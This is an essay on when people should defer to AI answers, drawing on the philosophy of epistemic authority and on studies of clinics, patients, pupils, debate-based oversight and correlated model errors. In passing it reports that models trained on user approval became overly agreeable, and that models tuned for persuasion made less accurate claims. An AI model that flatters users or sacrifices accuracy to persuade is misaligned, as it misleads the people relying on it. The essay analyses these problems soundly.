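The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks that people should sometimes go further and set their own reasons aside. The "pre-emption thesis" in her 2012 book says that when an authority believes a claim, p, this gives me a reason to believe it that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" (quoted in *Epistemic Authority*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Her example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry, but doesn't weigh that against the law.

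According to *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014), it is reasonable to defer to someone only if you judge, as carefully as you can, that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself.

The main argument for pre-emption comes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an expert is right more often than you are, and you form your own view first, then give the expert's view extra weight when the two conflict. Your error rate equals the expert's whenever you end up agreeing with them, but you keep your own, higher error rate whenever you still disagree. You can therefore match the expert only by following them every time.

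Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects both the thesis and the argument. Zagzebski accepts that a patient should ignore a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, because the patient is surer that this is too many than that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey replies that advice can strike someone as outrageous only if they compare it with other things they know, which means they are weighing evidence. She also worries that pre-emption would make the beliefs of people raised among white supremacists rational, since they may sincerely judge that their group is the best guide to the truth.

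In response to Raz's argument, Lackey points out that someone could follow an expert every time without setting their own reasons aside, by counting the expert's word more heavily than those reasons. She also argues that following the expert every time is less accurate than following the expert except when you are certain the expert is wrong. She therefore thinks of experts as advisers. Jurors, for example, hear experts from both sides but must reach their own verdict.

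Raz explicitly assumes that you have no other relevant information, and Lackey's exceptions are cases where you do. The dispute about accuracy therefore comes down to whether your certainty is a good sign that the expert is wrong.

People are often wrong when they feel sure. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, answers that people held with at least 90% confidence were right only 55% of the time. Suppose these people consult a system that is right 95% of the time on the same two-choice questions, and that its errors are unrelated to theirs. The person would be right and the system wrong in about 3% of cases (0.55 × 0.05), and the reverse would be true in about 43% (0.45 × 0.95). Someone who overruled the system whenever they felt sure would be right in only about 6% of those disagreements. If their confident answers were right 99.9% of the time, they would be right in about 98% of disagreements.

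Lackey also suggests making an exception when you *know* that the expert is wrong. That policy can't reduce your accuracy, but it is hard to follow because a false conviction can feel just like knowledge.

### When does checking help?

The same reasoning applies to any user who checks a system's answers. Suppose the system is right with probability a. By checking, the user corrects a share d of its wrong answers and spoils a share f of its right ones by replacing them with wrong ones. Compared with accepting everything, checking changes the share of right answers by

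(1 − a)d − af.

Checking therefore helps only if (1 − a)d is greater than af. As the system improves, the user has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to change by mistake.

| System's accuracy | Checking helps only if | Share of right answers that a user who corrects every error can afford to spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | d is greater than f | Any share below 100% |
| 80% | d is greater than 4f | 25% |
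| 90% | d is greater than 9f | 11% |
| 98% | d is greater than 49f | 2% |

Kim and colleagues' experiment with yes-or-no medical questions fits this model, because anyone who rejected a wrong answer had chosen the right one. People who saw first-person hedges rejected 47.8% of the wrong answers and 9.8% of the right ones, a ratio of nearly five to one. At those rates, checking beats accepting everything only if the system is right less than about 83% of the time. For Shaw and Nave's participants who received payments and feedback, the limit was at most 84%. Both groups were among the better ones at telling right answers from wrong, yet both would have lost accuracy by checking a system that was right 90% of the time. (In practice, people might reject fewer right answers from a system they knew to be that good.)

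The model gives all mistakes equal weight, but wrongly believing that two drugs are safe together can be far worse than wrongly believing that they are dangerous. If accepting a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, checking helps when k(1 − a)d is greater than af. With a system that is right 98% of the time and k = 20, d needs to be only about 2.5 times f, compared with 49 times when both mistakes are equally bad.

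The philosopher Arnon Keren argued against Zagzebski that when you and an expert disagree, it is sometimes better to suspend judgement than to believe either view. Zagzebski replied that the expert can also call a question inconclusive, and that you should suspend judgement when the expert does. Her reply works for a doctor who readily says "I don't know", but it is weaker for a chatbot that almost never declines to answer, like the ones in the European Broadcasting Union's test.

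The user may also have private information that affects the answer, such as how much they drink. The number a measures how often the system is right about the question it received, not about the user's situation. Often the best remedy is to give the system the missing fact and ask again, rather than overrule it.

Finally, users can check a chatbot's answer against another source instead of relying on their own judgement. A user who always adopts a pharmacist's answer when it conflicts with the chatbot's will be as accurate as the pharmacist, so this helps if the pharmacist is right more often than the chatbot. A less accurate source can also help if it is reliable on the points where it contradicts the chatbot. For example, a drug's official leaflet covers few questions, but a clear warning in it is a good reason to doubt a chatbot that mentions no danger.

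### Can an AI system be an authority at all?

Some philosophers think these arguments don't apply to AI, because an authority must have beliefs and be able to give its reasons. Others require only that it be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025), the philosopher Rico Hauswald takes the second view and argues that some AI systems may qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities". Lange agrees, and treats people's existing reliance on AI as a reason to drop the belief requirement, though people can also rely on things that are not authorities.

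Under the definition Lange uses, whether something is an authority depends on the person and the subject. A chatbot could be an authority on drug interactions for most of its users but not for a pharmacist, and a user with reason to defer to it about drug interactions might have no reason to defer to it about popular music.

In 2014, eight years before ChatGPT's release, Zagzebski argued that an authority is better informed than you are before it tells you anything, so even a satellite navigation system can be an authority for you. She adds that people can have a stronger kind of authority, which navigation systems lack because it depends on a relationship of trust.

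In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) deny that AI can have genuine expertise, drawing on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities and character. They still allow that AI can have "weak authority" in certain contexts, according to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*.

Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, rejects Hauswald's position, arguing that language models can't be authorities because they lack knowledge and nobody can hold them accountable. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) raises a related problem about accountability in the philosophy of science. On a widely accepted view, scientists who can't check each other's work need to trust one another, and this kind of trust is possible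 only between agents who can answer for what they do. Scientists now also depend on AI tools whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and the view doesn't account for this dependence.

These objections may settle whether "authority" is the right word, but they matter less for whether to believe an answer. A thermometer has no beliefs and nobody can hold it accountable, but it is reasonable to accept its reading over your own guess about whether you have a fever. Accountability gives professionals a reason to be careful and gives an injured patient someone to sue. With a chatbot, the lawsuit has to be against the company, like the one Sam Nelson's parents brought against OpenAI.

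Lange thinks that some AI systems could be authorities but opposes letting their answers replace people's own reasons. An AI's good record may lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. He also argues that AI rarely shows the signs of failure that people notice in human experts, such as hesitation. He proposes that users defer by default but hold back in four situations:

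- The question is outside the area in which testers have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system has plausibly not considered.

Lange presents this as a way of weighing an AI's answer with other evidence, but in practice it comes close to pre-emption with a list of exceptions, because a user who finds none of the four exceptions defers. Lackey makes a similar point about Zagzebski's account, in which people who defer to an authority must keep watching for signs that it has stopped being one.

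The first condition is the hardest to apply to a chatbot. A tool that reads one type of scan has a definite area of use, and Lange thinks some medical imaging systems come close to meeting his standard. A chatbot answers questions on every subject, including many that nobody has tested it on. Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities.

### What can a user find out about a chatbot?

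Deference also requires a way to tell good sources from bad ones. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. A chatbot's user often has only one source, but can look for the same kinds of evidence about it. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how people judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge.

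Arguments are the easiest of the five to get, since a chatbot will explain any answer on request. However, a novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or support the conclusion. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. He also considers quick, smooth replies a possible sign of expertise, but warns that skilled debaters can produce them without it. That warning applies even more to chatbots, whose replies are quick and smooth whether or not they are right. In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

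Lackey's advice on choosing an expert has a similar weakness when applied to chatbots. She suggests that people who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which explains things more clearly or listens better. Developers can train a chatbot to be clear, patient and attentive without making it more accurate, and a friendly manner can make people more willing to accept its wrong answers.

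A user can also get a second opinion by asking another chatbot, but its value depends on how independent the two are. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Suppose you think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 90% of the time tells you that it is true. The odds in its favour are now 9 to 1. If a second source agrees, you should multiply those odds by

P(second agrees, given that the first is right) / P(second agrees, given that the first is wrong).

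If the second source is also right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently, this ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds rise to 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If the second source repeats everything the first one says, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. Two chatbots trained on much of the same text are probably somewhere in between. If the second agreed with 95% of the first one's right answers and repeated 60% of its mistakes, the odds would rise only to about 14 to 1, or 93%.

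In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that dependent sources can add evidence. The value of agreement between chatbots depends on how often one repeats another's mistakes, which testers can measure but users can't see. Disagreement is easier to interpret because it gives the user a reason to look further.

Goldman's third kind of evidence is assessment by people qualified to judge, such as the examiners who award degrees and licences. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is test results from independent organisations. Anyone can look these up, and they give a chatbot's user far more test results than most patients have for their doctor. But a score is often for a specific model and settings, and the user may be reading answers from a free version or a summary above search results.

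A human credential is evidence of more than an exam score. Someone who has qualified as a pharmacist has usually shown that they can ask a customer about other medicines and notice when something is wrong. An AI system that does well on a pharmacy exam may lack these abilities, just as many models that do well on hard science questions fail at visual puzzles that almost anyone can solve.

Goldman illustrates how much interests can matter with a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Chatbot users can easily find out that the company wants customers to return, and that training on users' approval can make a model too agreeable, but they will find it much harder to tell whether this affected a particular answer. If several companies train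 their models in similar ways, asking a second chatbot may not reveal the bias either.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of all. Novices can sometimes check one even though they don't know the right answers themselves, because some questions that only experts can answer today will have answers that anyone can see later. In 2001, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell whether a repair worked.

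Chatbot users can build this kind of record for code or recipes, but mostly not for drug interactions, historical claims or legal advice that is never tested in court. On those subjects, they rarely get the feedback that taught participants in Jones and colleagues' study how reliable an adviser was.

### Thirty right answers in a row

Even when people can check the answers, a good record proves less than it seems to. Suppose someone checks 30 of a chatbot's answers and finds no mistakes. If the chatbot's error rate is e and its errors are independent, the probability of this happening is (1 − e)³⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

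e = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

If a chatbot answers all 30 of a user's test questions correctly, the user can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 9.5%. A chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time would get all 30 right in about 21% of such tests. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 2%, the user would need 149 correct answers in a row, or 299 to show that it is below 1%.

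These figures assume that the user notices every mistake. If the user notices only half, 30 apparently correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 19%.

The questions people check may also differ from the ones that matter, because people can most easily check answers about things they already know or can look up. Suppose a chatbot is right about 99% of such questions but only 80% of questions about combining medicines. A user who checks 30 of the easily checked answers has about a 74% chance of finding no mistakes, but would learn nothing about the risk of following its advice on medicines, even by checking more answers of the same kind.

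Shared testing is much more useful than personal experience for judging an AI model, because millions of people use copies of the same model, whereas a patient can learn little about other doctors from experience with one. An organisation that tests a model on 300 questions about medicines can inform all of its users, as long as they use the same version with similar settings. Goldman describes a similar inference about human experts, in which novices who have verified a few experts can draw conclusions about the people those experts trained. The inference from one copy of an AI model to another is stronger, but it holds only until the company changes the model.

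### Can a debate replace expertise?

If a user can't check an answer, two AI systems could debate it while the user judges. The system defending the wrong answer would face an opponent with just as much knowledge. Researchers have tested this approach, which is close to Goldman's idea that a novice can learn by seeing which expert rebuts the other.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no debate. When weaker language models were the judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The judges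 also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which suggests that the truth was easier to argue for.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier experiment with similar questions, used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single expert who defended the wrong answer in half the cases. Hearing from an opponent therefore seems to offer some protection against a persuasive adviser who is wrong, like the one Jones and colleagues used.

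Even so, judging a debate can be worse than deferring. The single adviser in the 2023 experiment was right only half the time, so judges had a lot to gain from hearing the other side. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who accepts every answer will do better than one who judges debates with 88% accuracy. Debate is more useful when the user doesn't know how reliable a system is or has a particular reason to doubt an answer.

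The judges in these experiments also lacked information rather than expertise. Any of them could have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it, and a genuine quotation gave them part of what they were missing. But a patient who reads a genuine quotation from a pharmacology paper may still not know what it implies about their tablets.

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested both situations, using weaker language models as judges. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, the judge was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. When the judge had the same information but was less capable than the debaters, as in some mathematics and science questions, debate did not reliably improve its accuracy. On every type of task, debate did better than a single adviser assigned to a random side.

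## What do people gain and lose by deferring to AI?

A correct answer doesn't help a user who ignores it, misreads it or left an important fact out of the question. To find out whether people gain by deferring to AI, researchers have to compare what happens to them with what happens to similar people who used something else. Most of the language models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. But several of the results depend as much on the users as on the model.

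### Kenyan clinics with an AI check

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised internship. In January 2025, Penda gave half of its clinicians AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, which was first released in 2024. The tool reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a colour, but the clinician still makes every decision. Green means no concerns, yellow marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

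Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which the tool made a difference. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI tool across 39,849 patient visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. The table gives the results for March and April 2025. The error rates in the last two columns are approximate and calculated from the two columns before them.

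| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

The panel still found a treatment error in about half of the visits. Its ratings are not very reliable, because two doctors rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict (0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The panel also judged visits by their notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the documentation rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study, chose the panel and took part in the analysis.

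The effect on patients' recovery is less clear. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network, which ran from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result partly because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for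 example, supplied 585 control patients and only 90 in the AI group.

Michigan Public reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures but doesn't mention that the raw count of failures was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. This trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some of its control group may already have learned from the tool.

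Expert reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes. They also found that clinicians made poor use of good advice. Of 1,000 red alerts, the experts rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in the rest. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

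The earlier study suggests that under-reliance of this kind can decrease. At first, clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved in about the same share of visits (35–40%) as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and showed each of them how they compared with their peers. Their share fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards, although the underlying model was the same.

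Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Of those given inappropriate medicines, 7.9% later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they wanted. A clinic that relied on patient satisfaction to check its AI tool could therefore favour bad advice.

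### Doctors who scored lower than the model they were using

In late 2023, 50 American doctors spent an hour working through written cases. Half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) graded the doctors' final diagnoses and their reasoning, including the evidence they gave for and against each possibility.

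The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. If the doctors with GPT-4 had copied its answers, they would have scored around 14 points higher.

That is a rough measure of what the doctors lost by relying too little on GPT-4, and it is probably too high. When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers wrote its instructions and gave it each case in full, while the doctors wrote their own questions. The grading also rewarded a thorough written argument, which language models produce easily. The study used few cases, and the margin of error around the 16-point lead runs from 2 to 30 points.

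In a later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. Doctors can therefore get most of the benefit of a model's knowledge on some tasks, though almost none on others.

### How good answers get lost

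Unlike doctors, most patients don't know which details of a case matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary people could use a chatbot to work out what was wrong with them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

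Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each played the patient in one or two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

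When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded a little under half the time. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for people in every group, with no clear difference between the chatbot users and the control group.

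The transcripts show that the information disappeared at two points.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss came before the model answered. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which steered the model away from other explanations.

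At least as much was lost after the model gave a relevant answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right ones from the models' suggestions. Two people gave reasons that treated the model like a person, and one of them said it had seemed "pretty confident".

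The models also made their own mistakes in conversation. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave someone in the UK an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

A more knowledgeable model would not have fixed much of this. Users named a relevant condition at most about 36% as often as the models could (34.5% versus 94.9%). If the models had been right every time and that ratio had stayed the same, the users' score would have risen by less than two percentage points. To match the control group, users would have had to name a relevant condition about half as often as the models could.

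Newer models might help if they asked about symptoms users left out and gave clearer recommendations, but a higher exam score would not show that they do. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% on topics where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have missed most of the difficulty real people had.

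The experiment has limits. Participants were acting out someone else's symptoms, and a person in real pain might describe their symptoms better, or panic and describe them worse. Naming a condition also matters less than knowing whether to call an ambulance, and the chatbots did no measurable harm to that decision. The three models tested are now more than two years old.

### Changing people's minds

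Chatbots can make people's beliefs more accurate when the conversation is about evidence rather than symptoms. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

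After a 20% fall, someone who had rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 would typically end up at about 64, so most believers would not become sceptics. But conspiracy beliefs are hard to shift at all. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. Costello and colleagues have since released a correction archive for the study's data, and its description still gives the reduction as about 20%.

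*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in 955 people. Telling participants that they were talking to a human expert instead of an AI made no significant difference. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) quotes the finding that the conversations worked for people who strongly distrusted AI. The arguments, rather than their source, seem to have changed these participants' minds, which is not quite deference. But few could have checked each fact, so they still had to take most of the evidence on trust.

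The same ability can mislead people if the facts are wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, all available by mid-2025. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These increases are proportional, so if an ordinary conversation shifted opinion by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 50% increase would make the shift 12 points. Both methods worked by getting the models to use more information, and wherever they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

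A model that has to produce as many facts as possible may run out of good ones and add doubtful ones that do none of the persuading, so the experiments don't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones. The participants had also agreed to talk about politics. Outside a study, many people would ignore a chatbot that argued with them or leave after one message.

The trade-off still matters for anyone who judges a chatbot by how convincing it is. Both GPT-4 Turbo's conversations about conspiracy theories and the political conversations relied on detailed factual arguments, and a reader who couldn't check the details would have had trouble telling which conversations were more accurate.

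### When the help is taken away

People who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres installed an image-recognition system, not a language model, that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres then used it on some days but not others.

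*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. The 19 doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI had made them less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it.

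The comparison has a serious weakness, because much else changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani argues that the heavier workload could explain the fall. He also doubts that such experienced doctors would lose their skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers did not record how long doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect how much they find.

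On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before the system arrived. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 21% in relative terms. If the Polish system had the same effect, unaided doctors seeing the same kind of patients should have found adenomas in about 21% of them (25.3 / 1.21). The unaided doctors found them in 22.4%. By this calculation, a change in patients or workload could account for the whole fall, with no loss of skill.

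Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, suggesting that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided groups had already got worse through using it. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need a group of doctors who never used the system during the same months.

Other studies are more favourable. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and found no sign of deskilling. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose with AI for doctors of all skill levels, across more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US hospitals for military veterans. Those doctors were working with the system, so the result doesn't show how they would do without it. But a three-month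 trial at Zhou's own hospital found no significant improvement, and the unit stopped using the system.

The evidence that AI can harm learning is stronger for pupils, because researchers can assign the help at random. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in late 2023. After a teacher reviewed a maths topic, one group practised with their books and notes, a second also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version that teachers had set up to give hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

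During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while pupils who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as those without it. The plain chatbot had helped pupils finish the exercises without learning how to do them.

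The main criticism is that the experiment was short and narrow. It covered one school and a few practice sessions, each followed almost immediately by an exam, so it can't show whether the harm lasts or whether pupils would learn to use a chatbot better over a year. GPT-4 also made many mistakes in school maths in 2023. A current model would make far fewer, which would remove one source of confusion but make copying the answers even easier.

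Some of Penda's clinicians seem to have improved by using AI. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among the others. Clinicians who saw the alerts were apparently avoiding mistakes before the tool flagged them, though some may only have learned to write notes that didn't trigger an alert.

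AI Consult and the hint-giving chatbot both left people to make their own attempt, which may be why their users did not lose skill. The plain chatbot let pupils skip that step. This explanation rests on very few studies, but it would be easy to test by giving the same people both kinds of help.

Losing a skill also does not always leave people worse off overall. Few people mind that owning a calculator has made them worse at long division. How much the loss matters depends on how often people will be without the help and whether they need the skill to notice when it is wrong. In the same roundup, the computer scientist Catherine Menon gives the example of a cyber-attack that suddenly leaves doctors without AI.

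### The same mistake for everyone

The gains and losses discussed so far affect individual users. When millions of people consult the same system, they may also share its errors.

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different adviser the same yes-or-no questions, and each adviser is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. About 100 people get a wrong answer to a typical question, and the group changes from one question to the next. Now suppose all 1,000 people instead ask one AI system that is also wrong 10% of the time and gives everyone the same answer. All of them get a wrong answer to about one question in ten, and none of them do on the rest.

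The average number of wrong answers is the same in both cases. The difference appears when people compare what they have heard. If three people with independent advisers go with the majority, they are wrong only when at least two of the advisers are, which happens with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If three people each get 10% of questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent, talking to each other and going with the majority answer reduces their error rate to 2.8%. If all three instead take their answers from the same AI system, which is also wrong 10% of the time, they always agree and their error rate stays at 10%. Their agreement may also make them more confident in the wrong answers. Families, newsrooms and juries depend to some extent on their members making different mistakes.

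Using several AI systems helps only if they fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

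*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. One likely cause is that the models train on much of the same text. In the European Broadcasting Union's 2025 test of real products, three of the four assistants made the same mistake, naming the late Pope Francis as the current Pope.

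Part of the measured similarity between models' errors could come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong on a question, two good models will both give the correct answer, and the test will record this as a shared mistake. That would make errors look more similar as models improve, since the best models get few other questions wrong. Some wrong answers are also tempting to everyone, including people.

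Human advisers are not independent of one another either. They read the same newspapers and repeat the same myths, and many would give the same wrong answer, 10 cents, to the bat-and-ball problem. A shared AI system makes the problem of shared errors worse only if its errors are more uniform than those of the sources it replaces. That seems likely when people would otherwise have asked their own doctor or teacher, and less so when they would all have read the top search result.

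One advantage of a single source of error is that a company can correct it for everyone at once. OpenAI did this when it withdrew its overly agreeable version of GPT-4o within days, faster than anyone can correct a popular myth. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and fewer people have a reason to object when everyone gets the same answer. Allan Tucker, another of the researchers quoted by Science Media Centre, warns that a biased medical AI could make mistakes "at a massive scale" without supervision.

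### What people would have used instead

Whether a person gains from using AI depends on what they would use instead. Bean and colleagues conclude on their website that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. Their results support this for naming a condition, at least for models from 2024. But the control group did no better than chatbot users at deciding what to do, and more than half of each group chose wrongly.

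Search works well for short factual questions, so a chatbot mainly saves time on these. Search helps non-specialists much less with specialist questions. The gain from deferring to AI should therefore be largest on hard questions that the user can state completely, such as one copied from a textbook. It should be smallest on questions about the user's own situation, where the answer depends on details they may not think to mention.

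A friend may already know some of those details, such as how much you drink, and could raise them without being asked. But friends are often less accurate. Jones and colleagues' comparison of AI and human advisers comes closest to testing this directly, but its human advisers were strangers. A friend's mistakes are also less likely to match the chatbot's, so asking both could be more useful than asking either alone, as long as the friend hasn't used the same chatbot.

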